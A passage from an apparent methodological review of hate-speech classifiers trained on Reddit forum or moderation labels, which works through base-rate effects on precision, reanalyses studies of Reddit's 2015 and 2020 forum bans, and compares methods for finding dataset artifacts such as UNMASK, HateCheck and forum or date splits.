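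Even when a classifier is meant only to reproduce a site's considered policy, moderation logs are imperfect labels because they also contain rushed decisions, temporary crackdowns and filter errors that nobody had time to reverse. If the classifier's own rejections go back into the training data, they will reinforce its earlier mistakes. A classifier trained on last year's decisions also needs new human decisions to stay current.

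The defence that a classifier only predicts what these moderators would do fails when a researcher calls the predicted removals hate speech, or applies the classifier to a site with other rules. The right target is then what the comment says, and more data of the same kind won't fix the mismatch. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, used moderation labels more cautiously, to help count comments that broke Reddit's macro norms but had stayed up. They trained classifiers on removed and unremoved comments and tuned them to catch 99% of violations, accepting that many flags would be false. Three crowd workers then checked each flagged comment without being told that an algorithm had selected it.

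## What happens to claims built on these classifiers

Researchers use hate-speech classifiers to support three kinds of claim: that a classifier is accurate, that a certain share of a platform's comments is hateful, or that an event, such as the closure of a forum, made people more or less hateful. A spurious feature raises the accuracy score when the test data come from the same source as the training data, and it makes hate look more common by adding false positives. It can also make hate appear to rise or fall when only the feature itself has become more or less common.

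Most of the causal studies below count words from a list instead of training a classifier. A word list works like a very simple classifier and has the same weakness if its words came from a hateful forum.

### What a precision of 0.87 means

The classifier that Saleem and colleagues trained on the anti-Black forum had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.73 on a balanced test set whose comments were labeled by the forum they came from. Its precision for hate depends on how many of the flagged forum comments were hateful. That precision is at least 0.87 if all of them were, but about 0.44 if only half were, or slightly more if some of the flagged comments from elsewhere were racist too. Nobody has measured that share, so the classifier's accuracy at detecting hate is unknown. If the classifier learned the forum's nicknames, its scores on the forum labels would rise but its precision for hate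 would fall.

### From a balanced test to a whole platform

The scores would be misleading even if every forum comment in the test were hateful and every other comment harmless, because half of the test comments would then be hateful, while very few comments on a real platform are.

The missing number is the false-positive rate f, the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags. In the balanced test, the classifier flagged 73 of every 100 hateful comments and 100f of every 100 harmless ones, so

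0.87 = 0.73 / (0.73 + f).

This gives an f of about 0.109. Suppose the classifier runs on 10,000 comments, of which 1% are hateful. It flags 73 of the 100 hateful comments and about 1,080 of the 9,900 harmless ones. In total, it flags about 11.5% of the comments, and only 6% of those are hateful.

Saleem and colleagues tried test sets with one hateful comment for every 10, 100 and 1,000 harmless ones, and describe the results as "similar to the performance on a balanced test set". They give no figures and say that the question needs more analysis. The table shows what to expect if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

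| Hateful to harmless comments | Recall | Accuracy | Share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 73% | 81% | 42% | 87% |
| 1 to 10 | 73% | 88% | 17% | 40% |
| 1 to 100 | 73% | 89% | 11.5% | 6% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 73% | 89% | 11% | 0.7% |

The claim of similar results could well be true of recall and accuracy. But for precision to stay at 87% with 100 harmless comments for each hateful one, the false-positive rate would have to fall by 99%, and changing the mix of comments would not by itself lower it. Precision also matters most to anyone who has to act on the flags. With 1,000 harmless comments for each hateful one, a moderator would read about 150 flagged comments to find a hateful one.

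### Estimating how common hate is

A researcher who treated the flagged share as the prevalence of hate would report 11.5% on a platform where the true figure is 1%, and 10.9% on a platform with no hate. This happens with any imperfect classifier, whether or not it relies on spurious features.

Because the negative examples were random Reddit comments, the false-positive rate is also a rough estimate of the share of ordinary Reddit comments the classifier would flag. The same calculation gives 16% for the r/fatpeoplehate classifier and 14% for the r/TheRedPill classifier. Together, the three classifiers would flag at least 16% of comments, and up to 41% if no two flagged the same comment.

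If the error rates are known, there is a simple correction. With r for the recall and π for the true share of hateful comments,

flagged share = f + (r − f)π,

so π = (flagged share − f) / (r − f). This turns the 11.5% back into 1%. But when hate is rare, the answer is very sensitive to small errors in f. A published precision of 0.87 could be anything from 0.865 to 0.875 before rounding, and over that range the corrected estimate runs from about 0.2% to 1.8%.

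Spurious features also make the false-positive rate, f, differ from one forum to another. Suppose the r/fatpeoplehate classifier flags 25% (an invented figure) of the comments in a friendly weight-loss forum because they mention calories. Correcting with the platform-wide false-positive rate of 16% would give an estimate that about 16% of the forum's comments are hateful, when none are.

Counting slurs gives a much lower estimate than the classifiers do. Di Lizia and Shevchenko searched nearly all Reddit comments from 2020 for terms on a list of slurs. Users who had not commented in the forums that Reddit banned that year used 1.76 slurs per 1,000 comments. The three classifiers would flag between 109 and 160 comments per 1,000. The two measures come from different years, and a slur count misses hateful comments that contain no slurs. The true rate is probably somewhere between them, but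 that range is too wide to be of much use.

Comparisons between groups are more reliable. People who had commented in the banned forums used 3.81 slurs per 1,000 comments elsewhere, more than twice the rate of other users. The slur list did not come from those forums, so the forums' nicknames are unlikely to explain the difference.

### When the errors change with the event

Constant errors distort a claim about change less. Subtracting the flagged share before an event from the flagged share after it cancels the first f in the formula and leaves the true change multiplied by r − f, which is 0.62 for the anti-Black forum's classifier. The measured change has the right direction but is too small. If hate doubled from 1% to 2% of comments, the flagged share would rise only from 11.5% to 12.1%.

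The errors do not cancel if the event changes them. One classifier flagged 70% of football comments in the football test. If it flagged 11% of all other comments, and a World Cup raised football from 1% to 5% of the conversation, the flagged share would rise by 2.4 percentage points. A researcher using the formula would conclude that hate had risen by almost 4 points, even if nobody had become more hateful.

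When Reddit closes a forum, its members have less reason to mention the forum's name and lose the audience for its running jokes and nicknames. They may stop using these words without changing what they think of fat people or Black people. A comparison group does not solve this problem, because people who never belonged to the forum hardly used the words before it closed.

In *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2021) tracked the distinctive vocabulary of 15 forums after Reddit banned them in 2020. For each forum, they removed the 10,000 most common words, then took the 100 that most distinguished it from the rest of Reddit. They say they used these words "not as a proxy for harmful speech".

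They compared users' comments in the 60 days before and after the ban, for the 100 most active members of each forum and a random sample of the others. Use of the forum's words fell significantly in 27 of the 30 groups. The exceptions were both groups from r/The_Donald and the most active members of the left-wing forum r/ChapoTrapHouse. The drop was largest in white supremacist and fascist forums, while members of dark-humour forums changed little. These results show how much members kept using their forum's vocabulary after it closed, but a researcher who had called the same words "hate speech" would have reported that the ban reduced hate in nearly every group.

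### The 2015 ban under two word lists

Reddit's 2015 ban is a good test of how much the choice of words matters, because Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured its effect with both their automatic word lists and much shorter versions that kept only the words raters judged hateful.

They identified 22,211 accounts that had posted at least five times in r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 that had done so in the anti-Black forum. They matched each account by age, number of posts and votes on its comments with one that had posted in related forums but not in the banned one. The gap in the table is the share of members' words that were on the list, minus the same share for the matched users. The rows for rejected words are calculated by subtracting the filtered list from the automatic one.

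| Members of | Words counted | Gap before the ban (percentage points) | Gap after the ban (percentage points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate | Filtered list | 0.13 | 0.01 | 90.6% |
| r/fatpeoplehate | Automatic list | 0.70 | 0.13 | 82.0% |
| r/fatpeoplehate | Rejected words only | 0.57 | 0.12 | about 80% |
| Anti-Black forum | Filtered list | 0.40 | 0.08 | 81.1% |
| Anti-Black forum | Automatic list | 1.17 | 0.48 | 59.1% |
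| Anti-Black forum | Rejected words only | 0.77 | 0.40 | about 48% |

If vanishing forum names had produced the fall, removing them from the list should have made it smaller. Instead, the filtered list gave the larger fall for both forums. The likely reason is that the rejected words were a mixture. Names and in-jokes probably did almost disappear, but "IQ", "welfare" and "cellulite" were also on the automatic list, and former members could go on using those in any conversation. Suppose that, for the anti-Black forum, names and in-jokes accounted for 0.30 of the 0.77 points and disappeared completely, while the ordinary words accounted for 0.47 points and fell by 15%. The total would then fall to 0.40, as it did. (The split is invented.)

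The large fall therefore remains after the most obvious spurious features are removed. The filtered list is still not neutral, because all its words came from the banned forums. Raters could remove words that weren't hateful, but they couldn't add hateful words the automatic method had missed, as Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge. If a former member of r/fatpeoplehate replaced one of the forum's coined insults with a common one, the amount of hate measured with the list would fall.

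### What the 2015 figures can't separate

The 2015 estimates have a bigger problem that better word lists would not solve. The figures cover everything members wrote on Reddit, so the "before" figure includes their comments in the banned forums. Closing the forums removed those comments, so the average would have dropped even if members' comments elsewhere had not changed.

This effect can be very large. Suppose a member writes half of their words in the banned forum and uses listed words ten times as often there as elsewhere. If their rate elsewhere is 1, their overall rate before the ban is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. After the ban it is 1, a fall of 82%, even though the member writes exactly as before in every other forum. The ratio of ten is invented, but the share of one half is realistic for the most committed members. Saleem and Ruths found that more than half of the people who commented mainly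 in r/fatpeoplehate had made at least half of their comments there.

A list built from the forum's most distinctive words makes this worse, because those words are much more common inside the forum than outside. Comparison with the matched users doesn't correct for it either, since Reddit had not closed a forum they used.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues also looked at the other forums where former members at least doubled their activity after the ban, 1,201 for r/fatpeoplehate and 275 for the anti-Black forum. In these forums, neither the former members nor the existing users significantly changed their use of hateful words from either list. Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that the problem did not spread. That seems reasonable, although their test could have missed a small rise. But if former members had become much less hateful in general, their use of hateful words in these forums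 should have fallen, and it did not fall significantly.

Only Saleem and Ruths provide evidence from reading comments. They had an expert label 200 downvoted comments that r/fatpeoplehate members had written in other forums, 100 from before the ban and 100 from after it. The number that mocked fat people rose from 13 to 25, which suggests that some of the mockery moved into other forums. However, downvoted comments are not typical, and after the ban the members were less active overall and had a smaller share of their comments downvoted. Saleem and Ruths say they cannot tell whether this kind of hate speech fell overall.

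Some of the 2015 findings do not depend on any measure of hate, so spurious features could not affect them. About 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting after the ban, compared with 10% of the matched users. For the anti-Black forum, the figures were 19% and 16%.

The claim that members of the banned forums posted far less hateful language on Reddit as a whole holds up, mainly because Reddit removed the place where they posted most of it. These figures are not enough to judge the stronger claim that the members who stayed changed the way they spoke. Chandrasekharan and colleagues think the ban probably did not make the internet as a whole less hateful, because members regrouped on other sites such as Voat.

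### The 2020 ban and a cleaner measure

Reddit's 2020 ban can't be treated as a repeat of the 2015 experiment. It also covered left-wing forums and forums for offensive jokes, and it came during the protests over George Floyd's killing. The studies of this ban also measured different things, so a smaller estimate for 2020 does not mean that the ban worked less well than the 2015 ban.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided two of the earlier study's problems. They excluded all comments made in the banned forums, so the closures could not automatically reduce the count. This was necessary because the same users averaged 12.7 slurs per 1,000 comments inside the banned forums and 4.9 outside them.

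They also used a public dictionary of slurs, compiled by the company Surge AI, instead of words taken from the forums. They considered a toxicity classifier, which estimates how rude or offensive a comment is, but running the standard one on 1.8 billion comments was not feasible. They also thought it would measure the wrong thing, because Reddit's new rule was about hate and toxicity scores would have counted a great deal of ordinary swearing. Such classifiers give very high scores to obscene insults aimed at politicians, which are rude but do not attack anyone for belonging to a group.

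Di Lizia and Shevchenko identified 189,950 users who had commented in the banned forums between January and March 2020, and compared the change in their use of slurs after the ban with the change among everyone else. The affected users' comments contained 0.384 fewer slurs per 1,000 than expected, which they describe as a reduction of about 20%.

That percentage probably overstates the effect. It comes from dividing 0.384 by 1.86, which appears to be the average for all users in the data. The affected users' own average was 3.81, so the fall is about 10%.

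The reduction itself remained when Di Lizia and Shevchenko tested whether people used fewer slurs simply because they had moved to politer forums. The estimate was still 0.303 when they compared each user's comments within the same forum over time, and 0.304 when they compared users in the same discussion thread. They found no such effect for users of similar forums that Reddit had not banned.

Even a general dictionary of slurs can pick up topics by mistake. Di Lizia and Shevchenko report that topic-specific terms, mainly proper nouns, caused the vast majority of false matches. If a television character's name is spelled like a slur, fans who discuss the character appear to be using slurs. A change in what people talk about could then look like a change in hate, as it did with football. Di Lizia and Shevchenko checked the matches by hand in the forums where matches were most common. The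 comparison within threads also helps, because people in a thread are usually discussing the same topic.

Users of the left-wing banned forums encountered about 20 misogynistic terms per 1,000 comments, compared with 1.4 in the right-wing ones. The difference may be real, but a single term with a local meaning could also produce a gap of that size in a few forums that share a sense of humour, so the result may deserve another look.

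The dictionary also misses hate expressed in coded or ordinary language. Former members could have switched to terms it does not include, although Di Lizia and Shevchenko argue that the sudden ban gave members little chance to agree on new ones. A lower rate of slurs also doesn't necessarily mean fewer slurs in total. The most committed quarter of the affected users wrote about 5% more comments elsewhere after the ban, which would offset about half of the reduction in total slurs from a 10% fall in their rate.

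The claim that the 2020 ban reduced hate outside the closed forums therefore still holds under a cleaner measure if "hate" means recognisable slurs. The effect is modest, and the evidence does not cover other kinds of hateful speech.

### Toxicity scores after the same ban

Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Ban*, used the toxicity classifier Detoxify to study the 2020 ban. They followed 16,828 regular members of 15 banned forums for seven months before and after the ban. They compared only comments made outside the banned forums, so the closures did not automatically lower their estimate. Di Lizia and Shevchenko write that neither this study nor the study of the 2015 ban excluded the banned forums, but that is true only of the 2015 ban study.

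Cima and colleagues found that the users who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, as scored by the classifier Detoxify. A toxicity score is less likely than a forum's own word list to fall just because the forum's jargon disappeared. But it measures rudeness as well as hate, and these users might only have sworn less. They also compared Detoxify with another toxicity classifier, Perspective, on 10,000 comments and found a correlation of 0.87. The two classifiers give similar scores, but they could still make the same mistakes.

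The study's more serious weakness is its lack of a comparison group. The average toxicity of all Reddit users may have changed over those 14 months, which included the start of the pandemic, the protests and a presidential election. The 6.6% estimate could be too high or too low, and there is no way to tell from these data.

The same weakness affects Cima and colleagues' claim that the ban caused 15.6% of the users to leave Reddit. They had no comparison group, and some people stop commenting in any seven-month period. Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied a much larger group of members, used a comparison group, and saw no visible difference in how many people left.

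Cima and colleagues also found that 5% of users increased their toxicity by more than 70%, which they interpret as resentment of the ban. Resentment may explain some of these increases, but a few angry comments are enough to raise a usually polite person's toxicity by 70%, and some users would show such a rise between any two periods. Without knowing how many people outside the banned forums had a similar increase, we cannot tell how many of these cases the ban caused.

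### Does joining a hateful forum make people more hateful?

*Quantifying How Hateful Communities Radicalize Online Users* examined the opposite question, whether people use more hate speech elsewhere after they join a hateful forum. It covered r/fatpeoplehate, r/Incels and two anti-Black forums. Three raters scored each forum's 300 most distinctive words from 0 ("not a hate word") to 2 ("always a hate word"), and the researchers kept words that totaled at least 4 out of 6.

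They treated a user's first post in the forum as the moment of joining, and matched each new member with a similar user who never joined. They then fitted one straight line to the use of hateful words before that day and another to their use afterwards. The jump between the two lines is the estimated effect of joining.

| Forum joined | Immediate rise in hateful words elsewhere |
|---|---|
| The anti-Black forum banned in 2015 | 3% |
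| r/Incels | 30% |
| r/fatpeoplehate | 38% |
| The other anti-Black forum | 40% |

The study warns that its word lists are "overfit to each studied subreddit", meaning that they match each forum's language too closely. It therefore excluded comments that new members made in the forum they had joined. This prevents the most obvious error, in which people seem to become more hateful because they have started posting where the listed words are common.

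It does not remove the problem entirely, because a new member learns the forum's insults and may use them elsewhere in place of others that aren't on the list. The count would then rise even if the person was no more hostile than before. The study also found that members used less of the forum's slang elsewhere and relatively more of the milder insults, so a list based on the forum's language could also miss some of the hostility they express outside it.

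The timing is harder to interpret than the words. New members were already using more and more hateful words before they first posted in the forum. The researchers suggest that some had been reading it for a while, in which case its influence began before they officially joined. But people may also join when their interest in a subject peaks, and write more about it everywhere at that time. The later decline in their use of hateful words fits this explanation, although the researchers also found that accounts that used the most hateful language tended to disappear sooner.

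The result depends heavily on the starting point. For r/fatpeoplehate, the immediate rise was 38%, but the increase from the beginning to the end of the period studied was 320%. The period ranged from 30 days on each side of joining for the anti-Black forum banned in 2015 to 310 days for r/Incels. The researchers note that short periods give uncertain estimates, so the 3% figure could easily be compatible with no effect.

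People who joined these forums used more of the listed words elsewhere around the time they joined, and simply posting in the forum cannot explain the rise. These word counts cannot show how much of it was new hostility, how much was new vocabulary, and how much would have happened without the forum. An independent slur dictionary like the one used for the 2020 ban would help separate vocabulary from hostility, but it would not show why people joined when they did.

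## Ways of finding artifacts in a dataset

A researcher who suspects that a forum's nickname has become an artifact needs only a word count to show that it correlates with the label in the training data. Showing that a classifier uses the nickname requires experiments on the trained model. Showing that the classifier makes mistakes because of it also requires test comments with known correct labels, and platform-derived labels are no substitute for those. All the audits of hate-speech data in this section that tested a hate or toxicity model used labels from human readers.

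### Correlations in the data

Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, collected the usual checks into one set of programs. The programs count how many texts each author wrote and when, rank the words in each class by PMI, and run a topic model over several datasets at once. If a dataset includes each annotator's labels, the programs measure how well the annotators agreed. They also train a classifier on each dataset, test it on the others, and estimate how much each word contributed to particular predictions.

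Wich and colleagues ran these checks on five English and six Arabic datasets, mostly from Twitter, and found at least one common problem in each. Topic bias was widespread. In one English dataset, the words most typical of offensive tweets included "liberals", "conservatives" and "gun". In another, about COVID-19, the top words for hostile tweets included "china", "virus" and "wuhan" but no insults. The offensive class of one Arabic dataset was largely about sport. Author bias was rarer. Of the seven datasets they could check for it, only the Waseem and Hovy tweets depended on a few accounts.

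Missing data limits these findings. Between 37% and 58% of the tweets in the English datasets that could be checked had disappeared from Twitter, and abusive tweets had disappeared more often than others. Only one of the eleven datasets included individual annotators' decisions.

The word rankings also depend on how they are calculated. Wich and colleagues' list for the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset includes "kat", "women" and "girls", but none of the football words that Wiegand and colleagues found at the top of their PMI list, which are the dataset's best-known artifact. Wich and colleagues' list also contains very common words such as "like" and "think", which plain PMI seldom ranks highly, so the method behind it probably gave frequent words extra weight in some way.

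Most of these checks would work unchanged on platform-derived labels, since they only compare texts with the dataset's labels. On forum data, they would almost certainly rank the forum's name among the features most strongly associated with a label. The check on annotators would have no annotator data to use, although for moderation labels, records of disputes between moderators could partly replace it.

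### Removing a feature to see whether the model uses it

Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to find correlations and then test whether a trained model relies on them. They applied it to Civil Comments, a dataset that people labelled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, including Muslim, Black and female.

A language model first reads batches of comments without their labels and proposes recurring patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any comment, for example by checking for words on a list. On Civil Comments, it proposed 1,695 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 223.

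UNMASK then splits the labelled comments into two parts. It searches one part for patterns that occur significantly more often with a particular label, after correcting for the number of patterns tested, and keeps those that pass the same test in the other part. It drops patterns that predict the label poorly or probably define it, merges those that tend to occur together, and keeps the ten highest-scoring.

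The next step is to run a quick test of the classifier on comments that contain the pattern but have the opposite label. If a classifier treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity, it should wrongly flag harmless comments containing the word more often than harmless comments without it.

Patterns that pass go on to the removal test. The language model GPT-4o rewrites a comment so that the pattern is gone and as little else as possible has changed. The pattern's own code confirms the removal, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the meaning has survived. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. The effect on one comment is

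Δp = P(toxic | edited comment) − P(toxic | original comment),

and UNMASK concludes that the classifier uses the pattern if the average is clearly below zero. The table gives the average change in percentage points for BERT and a related network, RoBERTa.

| Pattern | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
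| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Terms about racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | −66.8 | −65.6 |

Six of the ten patterns contain identity terms. Together they cover six of the eight identities that annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female", even though the method did not use those annotations. A plain PMI ranking of the same data produced ten insults and no identity terms. The last three patterns in the table have no counterpart in the annotation scheme, so an audit that checked only the eight identities would have missed them.

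The table may overstate the size of the effects, because GPT-4o removes patterns together when a comment contains several. If a comment calls Muslims stupid, the edit removes both the religious keyword and the insult, and the whole fall is counted for each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the figures as upper limits. They also ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others. On BERT, nine of the ten patterns passed and interjections failed.

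It is also doubtful that derogatory terms are spurious. Removing "idiot" from a comment must usually make it less toxic, and when it does, the classifier is right to lower its score. The frequent "you" looks more like an artifact, though people tend to say "you" when insulting someone.

Ravuru and Srivastava also studied the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, where even the pattern with the strongest correlation failed the removal test on both networks. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, so the result for one model does not carry over to another trained on the same data.

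When labels come from the forum of origin, UNMASK should handle a nickname well, because code can detect it and an editor can replace it with another forum's name. The quick check would be less reliable, because the data contain fewer counterexamples when a cue predicts the label better. In the invented dataset of 20,000 comments, only four "not hateful" comments contained the nickname, so the check could use only those four.

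### Cues that no single word carries

Topic and writing style can't be expressed as simple true-or-false tests, and Ravuru and Srivastava say that UNMASK does not detect them. A fake-news study, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026), shows most clearly how much this could matter for forum data. It examined a popular collection of 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Each article's label depends on where it came from, as with a forum-of-origin label.

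Verma first trained a classifier on the articles' subject categories alone, and it reached a perfect F1 score because no category appeared in both classes. After Verma discarded the categories, deleted the name "Reuters" and removed duplicate articles, a classifier trained on the text still scored 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 single words with the largest weights lowered the score only to 0.926. The classifier had learned the difference between news-agency prose and web publishing, which was spread over far too many words to delete.

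The effect is probably weaker in Reddit comments, which are much shorter than news articles and follow no house style. But Khalid and Srinivasan showed that forums do have recognisable styles, so a classifier may still recognise a forum after its name and its hundred most typical words are removed.

### Functional tests

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) checks whether a classifier fails on any of 29 tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones. The researchers based the tests on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people who work for organisations concerned with online hate. Each harmless sentence closely resembles a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". The researchers generated most of the sentences by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the researchers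 kept the 3,728 on which at least four agreed with the intended label.

They tested two commercial systems and two copies of BERT, one trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and the other on the Founta tweets. People had labelled both sets. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system classified correctly.

| Test | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
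|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising statements (hateful) | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Criticism of hate that quotes it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| All 3,728 sentences | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

SiftNinja's good scores on harmless sentences mean little because it flagged almost nothing. Both BERT models were less accurate overall than a program that flagged every sentence, which would have been right 69% of the time.

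The most useful comparison for finding artifacts is between the two copies of BERT, which were trained on different datasets. Their F1 scores on held-out tweets from their own datasets were nearly identical, at 70.8 and 70.3, but one classified only 21% of the neutral statements about groups correctly and the other 59%. The held-out tests did not reveal this difference, which probably comes from the training data because the two copies have the same architecture. Both failed on negated hate, however, and the network itself may be the cause of that weakness. Röttger and colleagues say that their tests give only indirect evidence about where a weakness comes from.

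These systems date from around 2020, and newer ones may do much better. A later version, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), covers ten languages.

A good score on HateCheck shows only that a classifier lacks the weaknesses tested. HateCheck contains no language specific to any community, so a classifier that flagged every mention of r/fatpeoplehate could pass all 29 tests. Someone auditing a classifier trained on forum data would have to write new test sentences using the forum's nicknames and common topics, such as a dieter's question about calories. These sentences would have their own labels, so the test would not depend on the classifier's training labels.

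### Splits based on what the model has learned

HateCheck can find only the weaknesses that its designers thought of. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, looked for weaknesses that nobody had named. They trained a network on a dataset and recorded its *latent features*, the list of numbers it computes for each text just before choosing a label. Texts that the network treats as similar have similar numbers. They grouped the texts by these numbers and moved whole neighbouring groups into a test set containing a tenth of the data, keeping the share of hateful texts the same. Then they trained a new network on the rest.

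One test of a new way to split data for training and testing used two datasets that people had labelled after a keyword search. On 22,317 Reddit comments, four networks had F1 scores for hate of about 82 with a random split and mostly between 0 and 25 with the new split. Flagging every comment as hate would have scored 38. On the second dataset, HateXplain, the average F1 score over three classes fell by around 36 points, to the level of guessing or below.

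On a separate random sample of HateXplain, networks trained on the new split did about as well as those trained on a random split, so they had not simply failed to learn. The splits were also hard for networks other than the one used to make them.

But the result does not show which artifact was responsible, or whether there was one. Züfle and colleagues compared the drops in performance with text length, rare words, target groups, keywords and other properties, and found that no single property explained the drops in both datasets. In one split they plotted, the test set was a cluster of mixed examples between the hateful and harmless regions. These may well be borderline cases that would be hard for any classifier. The researchers regard the splits as a worst case and say real performance is likely to be better.

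When posts are labeled by the forum they came from, the groups might reflect jargon or subject matter, and someone could read a sample from each group to find out. The score alone would be hard to interpret, because a network would score lower for classifying harmless chatter from a forum labeled hateful as not hateful.

### Testing a collection rule

Sometimes an auditor can suspect a particular artifact from how the dataset's creators said they collected it. In 2022 Wiegand and two co-workers published a dataset of tweets with one grammatical pattern, in which a group such as Muslims or women is the subject of a negative verb, and people labelled each tweet as hateful or not. In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) trained three standard algorithms on this dataset and tested whether they could recognise hate in human-labelled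 tweets with no fixed pattern. The table gives F1 scores averaged over both classes.

| Test | Support vector machine | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets from the same dataset | 74.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| Varied tweets | 53.2 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Varied tweets, with more clearly harmless negatives | 51.8 | 44.1 | 59.9 |
| Varied tweets, only hate against groups in the training data | 58.3 | 52.4 | 65.3 |
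| Varied tweets, after adding a fifth of them to the training data | 64.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

The scores fell by 15 to 21 points. Parent and colleagues checked two other explanations for the drop. Easier negative examples did not help much, so the negatives were not the problem. Testing only on hate against familiar groups recovered 1 to 7 points, so unfamiliar groups explained a small part of the drop. Training on some of the varied tweets recovered most of the loss for two of the algorithms, which shows that they were not impossibly hard to classify. Parent and colleagues conclude that the collection rule had biased the dataset.

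The evidence for a grammatical artifact in particular is weaker. As Parent and colleagues acknowledge, the two datasets also had different annotators, who probably differed in what they counted as hate. Adding varied tweets to the training data would help with those differences too. Rewriting the original tweets in other grammatical forms would have been a more direct test.

The pattern is also an unusual artifact, if it is one. It restricted which tweets entered the training data, but both hateful and harmless tweets there had it, so it could not predict the label, and counting correlations within the dataset would not have revealed it. Taking every comment from one forum is also a collection rule, but it applies only to the positive class, so features peculiar to the forum do predict the label.

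### Why a random split hides forum cues

A random test set has the same weakness as cross-validation. In the invented dataset, a random tenth would contain about 40 forum comments with the nickname and probably at most one from elsewhere, so the classifier could label nearly all of them correctly by relying on the nickname. To expose the cue, the test set has to differ from the training set in whatever the classifier may have memorised.

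The obvious method is to hold out whole forums, putting every comment from them in the test set. If comments are labeled by forum of origin, this requires at least two hateful forums, preferably with the same target, and different harmless forums in the training and test sets. Saleem and colleagues trained on one hateful forum and tested on another with a different target, so the change of forum and the change of target are both possible causes of the poor results.

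Holding out forums is easier with moderation labels, because each forum supplies both removed and unremoved comments. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a system to assist moderators and tests it on 30 subreddits drawn at random from the removal data of Chandrasekharan and colleagues, after excluding the subreddits used for training. This exclusion matters because knowing the subreddit can help predict the label, even though it does not decide it. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that models with knowledge of the subreddit consistently predicted moderators' decisions better than models without it. In a random split, a classifier that recognised a subreddit from its jargon could gain the same advantage.

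Forums share members, so splitting a dataset by forum can still leave the same authors on both sides. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024) faced this problem when predicting which users would leave Reddit after the 2020 ban. It trained on 14 banned subreddits, tested on the fifteenth, and warned that a large overlap in users would leak information into the test. Assigning all of each author's comments to one side prevents this, but it works badly if a few people wrote most of the hate. In the Waseem and Hovy data, for example, either the training set or the test set would have almost no racist tweets.

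### Holding out a period

Splitting by date is straightforward if the dataset has dates. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared a date split with a random split on five human-labelled datasets. For the date split, they sorted the abusive and harmless texts separately by date, then trained on the first 70% of each, used the next 15% to choose settings, and tested on the last 15%. This kept the share of abuse the same in all three parts.

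On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, which span almost three years, RoBERTa's F1 score fell from 83.3 on a random test set to 66.3 on later tweets. A language model that had not been trained on the dataset scored higher on the later tweets (71.5) than on the random test set (64.3), so the later tweets were not simply harder. On the Founta tweets, RoBERTa's score fell by only 0.5 points, but those tweets cover just ten days, so the split was a weak test. On a Chinese dataset spanning eight years, the fall was only 0.7 points, perhaps because the dataset was all about sexism.

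Sorting the classes by date separately has a drawback that Jin and colleagues do not discuss. If most of the abuse comes from one year and most of the harmless text from the next, the cut-off dates will differ, and a classifier can use the events of each year as cues. A single cut-off date for both classes avoids this, but the share of abuse then differs between the training and test sets.

A date split also misses any cue that stays the same over time. In the fake-news collection, Verma found that testing on later articles barely affected the scores, because the publishers' styles had not changed. Testing on different subjects lowered the scores more. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones (maximum 1), fell from 0.9995 to 0.948 for a simple classifier and from 1.000 to 0.871 for a neural network. The neural network had scored higher on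 the random split.

Even after the split by subject, the source remained a possible artifact, because the real articles on both sides came from Reuters. Verma also tested the classifiers on a separate collection of political statements averaging 18 words, and they ranked true and false statements little better than chance. Some of that failure must come from the change of format.

A split by forum could miss artifacts in a similar way. Members of many hateful forums complain about Reddit's administrators and worry about bans. If such complaints are rarer in the harmless forums, they will predict the label in both the training and held-out forums, and the classifier's score will not drop. The held-out comments are also still labeled by forum of origin, so people have to read and relabel some of them. A few hundred may be enough, as they were in the football test.

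## Rebalancing the data and other repairs

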